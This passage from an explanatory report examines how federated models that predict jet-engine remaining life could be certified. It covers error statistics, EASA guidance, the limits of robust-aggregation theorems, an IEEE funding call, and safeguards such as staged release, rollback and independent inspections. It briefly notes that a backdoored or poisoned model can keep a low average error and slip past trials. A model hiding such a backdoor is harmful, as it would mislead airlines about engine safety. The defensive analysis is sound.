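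FedAvg without an attack gave an RMSE of 16.6 cycles. If a model with that RMSE has errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, it overestimates an engine's remaining life by 50 cycles or more about 0.13 per cent of the time. But a model could have the same RMSE if it overestimated by 50 cycles on 11 per cent of engines and was almost exactly right on the rest, which would make the dangerous error about eighty times as likely.

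Five runs also give very little information about how often training goes wrong. If all five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the engine study, one of Krum's five runs under attack ended with about twice the error of the others. With one bad run in five, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent.

If $N$ independent tests produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is roughly $3/N$. To show that a dangerous output occurs less than once in a million uses, an airline would need about three million tests without a failure. C-MAPSS has only 709 training engines. Retraining the model with more seeds and testing it on the same engines wouldn't supply the missing evidence, because it adds no new engines, faults or attackers.

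EASA's concept paper describes a way to estimate a model's error in service. The applicant measures the error on the available data and adds a margin for how much worse the model may do on new data. If a model misses 2 per cent of warnings in tests and the margin is 1 percentage point, the estimate for service is at most 3 per cent. EASA points out that these are averages and acknowledges that they are difficult to link to the probabilities in a safety analysis. A model's average error can also be low even if it contains a backdoor.

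The theorems about robust aggregation don't fill this gap. Let $D$ be a dangerous failure and $b$ the actual number of Byzantine clients. Then

$$P(D) \le P(b>f) + P(D \mid b\le f)$$

A theorem assumes $b \le f$, so it cannot give the first probability. It does not give the second either, because it bounds the error in the combined update or the honest clients' average loss, not the probability that the model misses a failing engine. Even if every client is honest, the federation can train a model that misses one. In the seven-airline example with a shared supplier, the first term alone is about 0.001, so no improvement to the aggregation rule could bring the bound down to one in a million.

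### A call for better defences

The IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society invited proposals on avionics security, due by 22 May 2026. One of the call's five challenges is to develop federated learning across avionics and drones that withstands poisoned and malicious updates, despite dissimilar data and limited bandwidth. Proposals could cover Byzantine-tolerant aggregation, detection of malicious clients, and ways to validate updates.

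Applicants must use an existing open-source framework with data from simulated drones. The call includes a short paper by Nagothu, Bao and colleagues describing the framework. They propose robust aggregation, checks on updates, added noise for privacy, and secure aggregation. Noise and secure aggregation make updates harder to check, and the paper doesn't explain how to reconcile these measures. The server it describes combines updates with federated averaging.

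Nagothu and colleagues suggest useful measurements, including how detection accuracy falls as the share of malicious clients grows and how long the system takes to detect an attack, but they give no results for any of them.

The society planned to fund up to four projects at no more than $25,000 each, with software and a technical report due on 22 October 2026. It promised to make the solutions public, with papers to follow at IEEE conferences. There were five challenges and at most four awards, so the challenge on poisoned updates might not be funded. The budget suits a proof of concept in simulation, but regulatory approval would require much more testing. Applicants also propose their own performance measures, so the results may be hard to compare.

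### Safeguards outside the aggregation rule

EASA warns that no known protection for machine learning works in every case, and that these protections may weaken faster than protections for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. Airlines can do much of this with measures that work with any aggregation rule on the server.

The first is to release a new model in stages. An airline could run it beside the old one for some months without acting on its advice, then use it on a few aircraft. On a twin-engined aircraft, it could use the new version for one engine and the old version for the other, so that an error only in the new version cannot affect the advice on both engines. The trial may be long, because an estimate of 100 remaining flights may take 100 flights to check. The trial can also miss a backdoor whose pattern never appears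 during it, so the tests with known patterns described earlier are still necessary.

The airline should also keep the last approved version of the model ready to use, and decide in advance what would make it switch back, such as a certain number of missed warnings in a month. EASA similarly asks applicants to set measures, thresholds and evaluation periods before a system enters service. Restoring the old model corrects only future advice, so the airline must also find and inspect every engine whose inspection it postponed on the bad model's advice.

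Choosing a safe model version to restore requires a record of who sent which update. Each client could sign its update, the round number and a fingerprint of the model it started from, and the server could record the aggregation rule and its settings. For six airlines and fifty rounds, the updates to the 30,018-parameter engine model would take up only about 36 megabytes. If storing them centrally would expose private data, the server could keep signed fingerprints of the updates, and each airline could keep its own updates for an auditor to inspect.

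If investigators find that an airline has been compromised since round 20, they can restore the model from before that round and repeat the training without that airline. They can't just subtract its updates from the final model, because every honest update after round 20 started from a model the airline had already influenced.

Independent checks on engine health matter most, because they can catch a dangerous error whatever caused it. Engineers can look inside an engine with a small camera, test its oil for metal particles, or apply fixed limits to temperature and vibration. Suppose the shared model misses 1 in 10 failing engines and the separate check misses 1 in 20. Both will miss only 1 in 200 if their errors are independent, but could miss as many as 1 in 20 if they depend on the same faulty probe.

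EASA asks applicants to check that redundant components have uncorrelated errors. Three computers running copies of one shared model would all respond to the same backdoor, so a vote among them would not protect against it.

The FAA reasonably asks why a backup of this kind, if it is safe enough to rely on, isn't used all the time. For engines, the reason is mainly cost. A fixed inspection schedule takes aircraft out of service more often than necessary, and a shared model could help an airline choose better times within that schedule. Extending the intervals beyond the schedule would need much stronger evidence, because the airline would give up part of its independent check.
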